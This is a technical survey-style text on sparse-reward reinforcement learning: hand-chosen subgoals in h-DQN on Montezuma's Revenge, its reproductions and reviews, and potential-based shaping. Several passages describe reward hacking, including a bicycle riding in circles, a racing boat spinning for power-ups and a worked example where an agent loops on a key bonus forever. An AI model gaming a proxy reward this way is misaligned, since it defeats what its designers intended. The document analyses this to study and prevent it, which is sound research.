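# Hand-Chosen Subgoals and Designer Knowledge in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning

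## Sparse rewards, subgoals and what a designer must supply

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward that the environment gives for the task itself is called the task reward, or extrinsic reward in many papers. This reward is sparse when an agent acting at random hardly ever receives any. For example, a robot might earn a reward only when the last brick is in place, or a game might award its first points only after dozens of correct moves. Designers often deal with sparse rewards by breaking the task into subgoals, which are intermediate conditions such as touching a key or grasping a brick, and directing the agent towards them or rewarding it for reaching them. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one level of the agent picks the next subgoal and another learns to reach it.

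The designer often writes the subgoals by hand, which makes it hard to tell how much of the task the agent has learned and how much the designer had already solved.

### The key room

The standard example is the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game. The player controls an explorer, Panama Joe, who starts near the top of the room, which has a locked door in each upper corner. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the route to the key: down a ladder, across a pole to a raised platform, down a second ladder, left past a moving skull and up another ladder. Touching the skull or walking off a platform kills Joe. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the player earns 100 points for the key, then 300 for carrying it back and opening a door. The player earns nothing before reaching the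 key. The first level alone has 23 more rooms beyond the doors.

The room is enough to illustrate the basic vocabulary, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out in a long survey of hierarchical methods. A state is the situation at one moment: where Joe stands, where the skull is, whether Joe holds the key. An action is one basic choice, here one of 18 joystick inputs. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. After each action the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

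G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the distance from the start to the key at about 70 basic decisions. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, the key's 100 points are therefore worth about 50 to an agent at the start that is sure of getting there.

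That figure of 50 is an example of a value, the expected discounted return from a given state under a given policy. Many algorithms estimate a value for each action in each state, then take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best-known, does this by passing reward backwards. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The first time Joe takes the key, the estimate for the final move goes up. On later visits, the estimate for the move before it goes up too, and so on back to the start. Before that first success, every reward has been zero, so there is nothing to pass back.

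### Why random exploration fails

So the agent has to reach the key by chance at least once, and preferably many times. The simplest way to explore is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explain why this fails. They write the chance of reaching the key as a product of five chances: getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull and up the third ladder. If each were one in ten, the product would be one in 100,000. They report that in the actual game, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

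If a reward requires N particular actions in sequence, the expected search time grows exponentially with N. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. With 20 states, an agent acting at random needs on the order of 2²⁰ steps, about a million, to reach its first reward.

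Early agents scored little or nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, the deep Q-network that had learned many other Atari games from the screen, scored 0. The best system Kulkarni and colleagues cited, a parallel version of DQN called Gorila, averaged 4.16 points. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a different algorithm, A3C, still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with no exploration bonus had visited two rooms after 50 million frames, while one that earned a bonus for unfamiliar states had visited 15.

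OpenAI's random network distillation, a curiosity method described in *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, has since passed average human performance on the game without demonstrations. But the game is still hard for agents that lack special help with exploring. In Lintunen and Machado's October 2026 comparison, DQN and its two stronger descendants, Rainbow and IQN, each have a median score of 0. DreamerV3, which practises inside a learned model of the game, reaches 2,524. Their own agent, Wayfarer, which finds its long actions for itself, reaches 5,108, against a human reference score of 4,753.

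### Two remedies

One common remedy is a shaping reward, which the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports a simple test of it in this room. When the experimenters rewarded an agent for reaching a series of hand-specified places along the route, its mean score rose to 400, the points for the key plus a door, and it consistently left the room.

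Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of completing each of the five stages. Without intermediate rewards, it has to complete all five in one attempt, which takes about 100,000 attempts (10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10). With a reward after each stage, it can master the first ladder in about ten attempts, then the rope in about ten more, and so on, for a total of about 50. Real learning is slower, since one success is rarely enough to establish a behaviour.

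The agent now maximises the sum of both rewards, so a large enough bonus can make some other behaviour earn more reward than doing the task. In the classic example, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles. The standard fix is potential-based shaping, in which the bonus is only the discounted change in a score given to each state.

The other remedy splits the agent into a meta-controller and a controller. The meta-controller picks a subgoal from a list based on the state, such as "the second ladder". The controller then picks basic actions until the episode ends or a completion test detects that Joe has reached the subgoal. The controller receives an intrinsic reward for reaching it. The meta-controller receives any task reward earned along the way, then picks again. Kulkarni and colleagues' hierarchical DQN is the best-known agent of this type.

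Splitting the agent into a meta-controller and a controller shortens the search at the top level. With six subgoals and a route that needs four of them in order, picking at random finds the route about once in 6⁴ = 1,296 attempts. This assumes that the controller can already reach any subgoal the meta-controller selects, so the subgoals must also be close enough together for the controller to find each one by chance.

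The theory behind such agents comes largely from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which extended the notion of an action to include options. An option is a policy with a stopping rule, used as one long action. In the full definition that Klissarov and colleagues give, an option consists of the set of states where it may start, the policy it follows, and a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A subgoal is a condition that an option may reach. "Go to the key" becomes an option once the controller has a policy for getting there and a rule that ends the attempt when Joe touches the key. As The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* observes, options do not explicitly address how to segment a task.

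### What the designer supplies

Someone or something has to divide the task into subgoals. Designer knowledge is anything about solving the particular task that people supply and the agent does not learn. It can enter any subgoal scheme in four places.

The designer's most visible contribution is the subgoal list. If the list holds only the key, the controller faces the same 70-decision search that DQN failed to complete, but if it includes the ladders, the designer has already worked out part of the route. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched decomposition can slow learning, and that confining an agent to a fixed set of options may rule out the best behaviour. Their example is a ready-made skill for opening doors, which fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

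Each entry on the list then needs a completion test, the program or model that decides whether the agent has reached the subgoal. A person can understand "Joe touches the key", but the agent receives a grid of pixels. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* uses a library written for this game that matches image templates. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) identifies objects by colour and gives each one a pair of coordinates. A test that reads the game's memory can take little work to write, though a robot's workbench has no such memory to read. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* tracks its agents this way, by reading the number of the current room from a single memory address.

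The reward rule says who receives the reward for a subgoal and when pursuit stops. A designer can add the reward to the whole agent's reward, as in shaping, or give it to the controller alone. Pursuit may end on success, on death, or after a fixed number of steps. Klissarov and colleagues describe a fixed limit as a common device and mention stopping with a constant probability at every step as an alternative. The designer must also decide whether to reward a subgoal once or every time it is reached. This matters even in the key room, which has only one key. Salimans and Chen learned from their trained agent that the key reappears if the player waits long enough, so an agent rewarded for every touch could collect the bonus again.

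Finally, the designer chooses the training setup, which covers where episodes start, the order in which the agent meets the parts of the task, and how long an episode lasts. This setup can contain as much knowledge as a list of subgoals. Salimans and Chen used no subgoal rewards. They recorded one good game, using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, and started the agent one jump away from the key. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. On the blind cliff walk, the method reduces the search from exponential to quadratic, so 20 states take about 400 steps instead of the million that random search needs. In the full game, their agent scored 74,500.

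The number of lives in an episode also affects how difficult the room is. After a death, Joe reappears where he entered the room and keeps what he has collected. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* adds that the skull vanishes after one collision, so a second life makes the room much easier. An agent with spare lives can also take the key and then die on purpose, which *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) describes as a valid way out of the first room. An agent with five lives and an agent with one can therefore get the same score in this room after solving rather different problems.

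The eight cases that follow all use the same four headings: subgoal list, completion test, reward rule and training setup. They range from the key room to web agents of 2026 whose subgoals are written by a language model.

### Two questions

Hierarchy arguably removes some of the work of specifying intermediate rewards, though it may only move that work elsewhere. The designer of a shaping reward has to decide how much each bonus is worth against the others and against the task reward, whereas the designer of a hierarchy can name the conditions and let the meta-controller learn from the task reward which to pursue and in what order. Against this, Lintunen and Machado write that "to give the agent its subgoals is to assume what should be discovered". *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* suggests that on sparse-reward tasks an effective decomposition may matter more than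 a sophisticated learning algorithm. If so, whoever supplies the decomposition has solved much of the problem. In a neighbouring field, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say in *Correlated Proxies* that methods that constrain an agent shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

The other question is whether hand-chosen subgoals create the same proxy problems as shaping rewards. In these problems, usually called reward hacking, an agent scores well on a stand-in for the task while doing worse at the task itself. For example, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups and never follows the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen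 equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

This is a strict standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, the only pairs of rewards that rule out hacking are those in which one reward is constant. Almost any bonus could therefore go wrong in this sense, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular one does. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a test closer to practice. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and as hacked if optimising it produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. A reward for touching the key would probably qualify as a proxy, since players who touch it more often tend to score more. The concern extends well beyond games. *Reward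 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that exploiting a flawed proxy stops being a minor local error as models grow more capable.

In a hierarchy, the controller is deliberately trained on a proxy for the task reward. Its intrinsic reward depends on whether Joe reached the ladder, not on what it took to get there or whether the ladder was worth reaching. The meta-controller still learns from the task reward, however, so it can stop choosing a subgoal that doesn't lead to reward. How far this corrects for a badly chosen subgoal has to be judged from the cases.

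## Hierarchical DQN on Montezuma's Revenge with hand-chosen objects

Hierarchical DQN (h-DQN) uses deep Q-networks for both its meta-controller and its controller. Kulkarni and colleagues released a preprint in April 2016 and presented a revised version at a machine-learning conference that December. Their agent learned to take the key and open a door in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, scoring about 400 points an episode. It chose its subgoals from objects in the room, which it identified with a detector the researchers had built.

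### Two Q-functions and a critic

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen. h-DQN has two such networks. The controller's network, Q₁, rates the joystick actions while the agent pursues a subgoal g:

Q₁(s, a; g) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′; g) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, a′ is any action available there, E is the expected value and r is the intrinsic reward. Ordinary Q-learning would use the task reward for r and have no subgoal g. Because g is an input, the same move can have a high value when the subgoal is the ladder and a low one when it is the key. If Joe is 20 moves from the ladder and certain to get there, the best move is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83.

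A single Q₁ network serves every subgoal. Kulkarni and colleagues expected that what it learned about reaching one object would help it reach the others.

The meta-controller's network, Q₂, rates the subgoals:

Q₂(s, g) = E[ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ + γ · max over g′ of Q₂(s′, g′) ]

The terms f₁ to fₙ are the task rewards that arrive during the n moves the controller makes while pursuing g. This time s′ is the state in which the pursuit ends, and g′ is any subgoal the meta-controller might pick next. Each pursuit counts as one decision, so the discount applies once per pursuit, however many moves it takes. Suppose Joe can reach the bottom-right ladder in one pursuit and the key in a second. Reaching the ladder earns nothing and getting the key earns 100 points, so the ladder's Q₂ value at the start is 0.99 × 100 = 99, counting only the key's reward. The same 100 points were worth about 50 to an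 agent that discounts every joystick move.

A small program that Kulkarni and colleagues call the internal critic runs the completion test after every action. It gives the controller an intrinsic reward of 1 if Joe has reached g and 0 otherwise. The controller gets no reward for moving closer and no penalty for dying, though dying ends its chance to earn the 1.

### Training in two phases

An episode runs as follows.

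1. The meta-controller picks a subgoal. With probability ε₂ it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the subgoal with the highest Q₂.
2. The controller picks an action. With probability ε₁ it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q₁ for the current subgoal.
3. The game returns the next screen and any task reward, and the critic returns 1 or 0. The agent stores this step, with its intrinsic reward, in the controller's memory and adds the task reward to a running total.
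4. Both networks train on random samples from their own memories.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until Joe reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. The agent then stores the whole pursuit in the meta-controller's memory as a single entry: where it began, which subgoal it was for, how much task reward it earned and where it ended. If the episode is still running, the meta-controller picks again.

The controller's replay memory holds a million steps, and the meta-controller's holds 50,000 subgoal pursuits. Both networks take the last four screens as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

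Each subgoal has its own ε₁. The conference version sets it to 0.1 for any subgoal that the controller reaches more than 90% of the time, and to 1 for the rest. This is sensible because once the controller has mastered the ladder, Joe walks there almost without detours and starts exploring at random from there instead of from the top of the room. Taken literally, though, the rule could never work for the key, because a controller with ε₁ at 1 acts entirely at random and will not reach the key 90% of the time. According to the paper's next sentence, every ε₁ falls to 0.1 anyway, but the paper gives no schedule for the game.

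Training had two phases. For about the first 2.3 million steps, ε₂ stayed at 1, so the meta-controller picked subgoals at random while the controller learned to reach whichever ones it could. Both levels then learned together for about 2 million more steps. The pre-training probably matters a good deal, because a meta-controller that starts learning too early gets no reward for choosing the key when the controller cannot reach it yet.

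### The result in the first room

By the end of the second phase, the agent earned around 400 points an episode, compared with 0 for DQN and 4.16 for Gorila. Kulkarni and colleagues add that A3C-style methods had scored above 0, but only with hundreds of millions of frames. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a score of 400 means the agent has solved the first room. The experiment did not cover the level's other 23 rooms.

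The agent learned the easy subgoals first, such as the right-hand door and the middle ladder, and only later the key and the bottom ladders. The meta-controller at first picked all six subgoals about equally often, but by the end it favoured the key and the two bottom ladders.

In a sample game from the paper, the meta-controller first picks the key, and the controller runs Joe into the skull. On the next attempt, the meta-controller picks the bottom-right ladder, then the key, then the top-right door, and the controller reaches all three.

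The graph of the score covers only the second phase, so the 2 million steps on its axis exclude the 2.3 million steps of pre-training. A bigger problem for the comparison is that DQN and Gorila had no list of objects, so the gap between scores of 0 and 400 combines the effect of splitting the agent in two with the effect of telling it where the ladders and the key are. Separating these effects would require a flat agent, one without the two levels, that had the same information. Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues later reported a similar comparison for a related hierarchical agent, in which a flat agent with a comparable shaping reward did just as well on this game.

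### What people supplied

The results show six subgoals: the top-left door, the top-right door, the middle ladder, the bottom-right ladder, the bottom-left ladder and the key. All six are useful, since Joe uses the three ladders to reach the key and the key opens the two doors. A detector that returned everything in the room would presumably have included the skull, and the meta-controller would have had to learn not to send Joe there.

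Along with the four screens, the controller receives a mask, a black-and-white image that marks the location of the current subgoal from the list. The controller therefore never has to learn what a key looks like or where to find one, but it still has to learn how to reach the key and avoid the skull. It needs the mask at every step, so the researchers' detector remains part of the agent even after training.

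To test whether a subgoal was complete, the researchers wrote each one as a triple of an object, a relation and another object. The first object was always Joe and the relation was always "reaches", so the agent chose only the second object. The critic compares the positions of Joe and the chosen object, but the paper does not give the distance that counts as reaching it. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) says these tests rely on goal pixels that an expert provided. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the same form would suit other games. In *Asteroids*, for example, the critic could give a reward when a bullet reaches an asteroid.

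The reward rule needed very little input from the designer. Only the controller receives the reward, which is 1 for reaching any subgoal, whether the nearest ladder or the key, so the designer did not have to choose a separate value for each. The controller has no time limit for reaching a subgoal.

The training setup added the long first phase and the separate exploration rate for each subgoal. The researchers say that colliding with the skull ended the episode, so the agent apparently had only one life, which would rule out dying on purpose after taking the key.

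### What the agent learned

The controller learned all the movement, including how to climb, when to jump and how to get past the skull, from pixels and a reward of 1 each time it reached its assigned object. The meta-controller had to learn from the game's score that the key was worth getting, that a door gave reward only after the agent had the key, and that it was better to stop at a ladder on the way.

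This second problem is small once the list exists. In the sample game, two picks led to the key and a third led to the door. Random picking among six objects would produce that sequence once in 216 attempts. The agent earns its first 100 points by reaching the key, so it can learn the first part of the route before it has ever opened a door.

The designers found the objects, left out the harmful ones and provided a way to detect when Joe had reached an object, but they did not work out the size of the rewards or the order of the subgoals.

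The completion test can also pass when nothing useful has happened. If Joe walks to a locked door without the key, the critic still gives the controller a reward of 1. This is a small-scale proxy problem, but the meta-controller gets no reward for reaching the door, so nothing reinforces that choice. The controller can't collect the reward repeatedly on its own either, because the pursuit ends as soon as it receives the 1.

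### Two later runs of the same agent

Other researchers found the result hard to reproduce. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, used h-DQN as a baseline for a method in which a human expert also tells the meta-controller which subgoal should come next. They marked four stages in the room: the foot of the right-hand stairs, the key, the stairs again and the door. A stage counts as complete when at least 30% of the pixels in a small rectangle around its landmark have changed. This test takes almost no effort to write, but it counts any change in the rectangle, so in principle a passing skull could satisfy it as well as Joe could.

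At first h-DQN earned no reward under these conditions. Le and colleagues then changed the training so that the controller stored no experience until its first success, so its memory held at least one example of reaching a subgoal. They also cut the list of subgoals to two, the stairs and the key. Even so, no h-DQN run learned to reach the key. When the expert supplied the order of the subgoals, 89 of 100 runs learned both of these stages within 4 million frames, and 81 also learned the third. Almost half failed to learn the last stage, the long trip to the door, in that time.

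Le and colleagues blame the meta-controller's early choices. When it picks a poor subgoal, the controller spends its time in an irrelevant part of the room and fills its memory with failures, which slow all its later learning. They conclude that h-DQN can end up no better than ordinary DQN. They also found that a single network for all the subgoals forgot earlier ones as it learned later ones, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues had hoped that sharing a network would help. Le and colleagues trained a separate network for each subgoal in their own method.

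Two differences between the experiments might explain the failure. Le and colleagues do not describe a long pre-training phase for h-DQN, and the original agent may have worked because of its 2.3 million steps of practice on random subgoals. Le and colleagues' list also has no subgoal between the right-hand stairs and the key, where the original list has the bottom-left ladder, just past the skull. If that omission caused the failure, the choice of objects mattered even more than the 400 points suggest.

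*SDRL* (2018) also uses a hierarchical agent, but its designers supplied even more knowledge. They named six locations in the room and wrote logical rules for moving between them, which a planning program used to build routes. They defined 13 subtasks, each by its start as well as its end, for example "from the lower right ladder to the lower left ladder, without the key". Over 10 runs, the agent settled on the full 400 points after about 1.5 million samples, while h-DQN still could not reliably reach 400 after about 2.5 million.

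*SDRL* attributes part of its advantage to subtasks that are easier to learn than reaching h-DQN's objects. An h-DQN subgoal such as "reach the ladder" covers every possible starting place, whereas an SDRL subtask such as "from this ladder to that one" is a single short trip. The agent learned one of the 13 subtasks, going to the right-hand door without the key, but the planner then dropped it because it added nothing to the score. The planner thus succeeded at the same kind of correction that h-DQN's meta-controller has to make.

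### A chain with six states

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested their method, without the deep networks, on a toy problem where hardly any hand-picking was possible. States 1 to 6 stand in a row, and the agent starts in state 2. The action "left" always moves the agent one state to the left, while "right" moves it one state to the right half the time and one to the left otherwise. The episode ends at state 1, where the agent receives a reward of 1 if it has visited state 6 and 0.01 if it hasn't.

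The best plan is to choose "right" every time until the agent reaches state 6, and then to walk back. Under this plan, each move on the way out is a fair coin toss between left and right. Let p(k) be the chance of reaching state 6 before state 1 from state k. It is 0 at state 1 and 1 at state 6. In between, it is the average of its two neighbours, so it rises in equal steps:

p(k) = (k − 1) / 5

From state 2 the chance is 1/5, and the best possible average reward is

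0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

The hierarchical agent's reward averaged about 0.13 over 10 runs. Ordinary Q-learning settled at 0.01, the reward for going straight to state 1.

A score of 0.13 means that the agent reached state 6 in about 12% of episodes, compared with a possible 20%. Exploration accounts for roughly half of the gap, and imperfect learning presumably for the rest. The agent continued to choose a tenth of its actions at random, and half of those random choices were "left". Its chance of moving right on any step was therefore 0.475 rather than 0.5, which lowered the chance of reaching state 6 to about 16% and the average reward to about 0.17. Random choices of subgoal would lower the reward a little further.

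The subgoal list contained all six states, and the completion test only compared state numbers, so nobody had to know that state 6 was important. The agent learned to favour states 4, 5 and 6 as subgoals, and it visited state 6 more often over thousands of episodes. This is much closer to an agent that finds its own subgoals, but it is possible only because the chain is so short. Nobody could list every screen of Montezuma's Revenge in this way.

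The chain is weaker evidence about exploration than it looks, because an agent that picks both actions at random reaches state 6 in one episode out of 121, which gave Q-learning plenty of chances to receive the large reward. Random play would average about 0.018, more than Q-learning ended up with. Q-learning seems to fail for lack of memory. If the agent observes only its current position, as the description suggests, then state 2 looks the same before and after a visit to state 6. The reward of 1 always arrives on the final move from state 2 to state 1, so Q-learning credits that move, which the agent can make immediately without visiting state 6.

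A meta-controller can avoid this. If it picks state 1 as a subgoal while in state 6, the whole walk back counts as a single decision, and the reward of 1 is credited to the choice made in state 6. The hierarchy helps here, but perhaps by making up for a gap in the agent's memory rather than by improving exploration.

A Python reproduction on GitHub, *h-DQN*, covers the chain but not Montezuma's Revenge. It includes a version of the graph of visits to each state, but its developer writes that it does not yet replicate the published results.

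### The published reviews

NIPS 2016 accepted the paper and published six reviews of it. The reviewers raised most of the questions about designer knowledge that still apply to this kind of agent. The first reviewer liked the Montezuma experiment but called the set of subgoals "mostly handcrafted". The second wrote that the main problem in the field was to extract a hierarchy from data automatically, and that this paper left much of that work to the engineer. This reviewer also asked how many objects the room contained and whether two ladders counted as two subgoals.

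The fifth reviewer was blunter and found every mention of the goals "purposefully opaque". The reviewer thought the researchers had defined the goals by hand and should have said so, instead of making them sound like the output of an object detection method. The relation between objects was also defined by hand, so it made little difference how the detector found them. The reviewer also objected to the claim that the method decomposes the task in time. It looked to them more like adding useful structure to the reward signal, which is close to shaping.

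Both versions of the paper say little about how the program detected objects. In the preprint, the researchers "built a custom object detector that provides plausible object candidates". The conference version instead refers to "a custom pipeline", which is if anything vaguer. Neither explains how the program found the ladders, or whether it read the screen or the game's memory, a question the third reviewer asked directly.

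The conference version does clarify that the critic works from relative positions and that the agent must still learn which candidates are worth pursuing. The preprint had described the agent as "free to choose" any object. The conference version omits the preprint's figure of 2.3 million pre-training steps, although the third reviewer had asked how long that phase lasted.

Several reviewers complained that the paper omitted earlier related work. The first pointed to Peter Dayan's feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set tasks for the levels below them, and to a system by Bakker and Schmidhuber. The preprint discusses the feudal model, but the conference version leaves it out. The third reviewer compared the design, apart from its deeper networks, to one that Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1993. The fifth pointed to Connell and Mahadevan's 1992 work on robots. The combination with deep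 learning in h-DQN was new, as the first reviewer said, but using subgoals from a designer was already an old practice.

The first reviewer also found an error in the equation for Q₂. In the standard theory of options, a reward that arrives later in a pursuit should count for less, and the value of the next state should shrink with the length of the pursuit:

Q₂(s, g) = E[ f₁ + γf₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹fₙ + γⁿ · max over g′ of Q₂(s′, g′) ]

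The conference version keeps the original equation and adds a sentence explaining that discounting runs over sequences of subgoals, not single actions. Whether this is a mistake or a choice, the meta-controller assigns the same value to pursuing a subgoal for 20 moves as for 200 if both earn the same task reward and end in the same place. This matters little in the key room, where nothing depends on speed. In a task where speed affects the outcome, the meta-controller's values would understate the harm done by a badly placed subgoal, which they are supposed to measure.

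The third reviewer also criticized the missing time limit, asking what happens if the meta-controller sends Joe to the key after the key is gone, since the pursuit might never end. Kulkarni and colleagues list the ability to break off a pursuit among the things the agent would need to play the whole game.

They put the automatic discovery of objects on the same list, and elsewhere in the paper they call it an open problem in computer vision. The researchers did not hide the gap, even if they described their own workaround poorly. The reviewers did not object much to the hand-picking itself. The second wrote that leaving the hierarchy to the engineer was not a major flaw, as long as the paper discussed its limitations with that in mind. Even the fifth thought that admitting the goals were hand-made would not have lowered the quality of the work, because the agent still learned how to combine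 them.

Kulkarni's doctoral thesis, *Learning Structured Representations for Perception and Control* (2016), sketches how the detector might be replaced. The agent would record frames as it plays and treat whatever moves as a possible object. It would train a network to tell these objects from random patches of background, then test which moving object responds to its actions and identify that one as itself. Every other object on the screen would become a subgoal. This would remove the need for a hand-made list, but the skull, which that list left out, would become a subgoal too. The designer would still supply the idea that objects are the right things to aim for and that reaching them is what matters.

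## The same subgoal as a bonus, a potential and an option

One reviewer of h-DQN thought its subgoals served much the same purpose as a shaping reward. A designer who has a subgoal and a completion test can give the agent a bonus for reaching the subgoal, build the subgoal into a potential, or let an upper level direct the agent to it. The same subgoal can lead to very different behaviour depending on which of these the designer chooses.

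### Flags in a fixed order

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping. One of its test problems is a grid with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner and four numbered flags. The agent has to collect the flags in order and then go to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so the best policy finishes in the fewest steps on average. A move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise.

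The best move from a given square differs before and after the agent collects the first flag, so the state records the flags collected so far as well as the agent's position. Klassen (2016) explains this in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Shaping adds an extra reward F to each move from a state s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ, the potential, is a score that the designer gives to every state. For the flag grid, Ng and colleagues used

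Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of how many steps it needs to reach the goal. The trip has five legs, four to the flags and one to the goal. The fraction is roughly the share of the trip still ahead, assuming that the legs are equally long and the agent is halfway through the current one. Since every step costs 1, Φ₀ is a guess at the value of the state.

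If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after the fourth. The agent earns a shaping reward of 10 for each flag it collects in order, 5 for reaching the goal, where the potential is 0, and nothing for other moves. These rewards total 45 on any route to the goal, so the shaping can't favor one route over another. Here the potential amounts to a simple bonus for each flag, which the agent can't collect twice because n never decreases.

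Ng and colleagues found that learning was faster with either Φ₀ or Φ₁, a more finely tuned estimate, than without shaping. On a similar grid without flags, their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the average number of squares gained by a move towards the goal. They tried this potential at full and half strength. The best policy would stay the same even if these estimates were inaccurate.

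### Why the best policies survive

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two potential terms after r are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂ for Q* − Φ gives

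Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the first equation with r + F in place of r, so Q̂ gives the optimal values for the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Klassen notes that the same subtraction applies to any policy's values, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

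Adding up the shaping rewards along a path gives the same result. Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ of the first state, and no later choice can change that. The final state of an episode needs a potential of 0. Otherwise its potential is left over too, and the agent receives it as a bonus for stopping there.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward not based on a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the addition only multiplies the task reward by a positive number or the designer knows something more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

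The proof covers the best policy but not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose value estimates start at the potential. A potential is a first guess at the values, which the agent corrects through experience. If the guess matched the true values, the agent would have almost nothing to learn, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train it. A bad guess slows learning because the agent has to unlearn it.

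### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), describes the balancing stage. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

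In the second stage, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing none on the other half.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal beyond the last position earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so an agent that shuttles between two positions gains 1 every two moves. Without discounting, it can eventually gain more this way than from any fixed reward for reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back earns −4. A round trip then loses 2, as it did before the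 designer added anything.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball as well as a reward for scoring. The robot may collect so much reward from touching the ball that scoring hardly matters. Getting the ball is a sensible subgoal, but rewarding it every time causes the problem.

### A key worth 0.3

A small example allows an exact comparison of the three uses of a subgoal. An agent starts two steps from a key. An exit is four steps beyond the key, through a door that the key opens. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is no other task reward, and γ is 0.9. When the agent is on the key square, it can step off and back on, which takes two steps and counts as reaching the subgoal again.

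Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each entry to the key square. For an agent standing on the key, walking to the exit is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, since the reward arrives on the fourth step. The alternative is to keep stepping off and on. The first loop pays 0.3 on its second step, which is worth 0.27 now, and each further loop is worth 0.81 times the one before:

0.27 + 0.81 × 0.27 + 0.81² × 0.27 + … = 0.27 / 0.19 = 1.42

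This is nearly twice the value of leaving, so the agent's best policy is to earn the key bonus forever and never collect the task reward.

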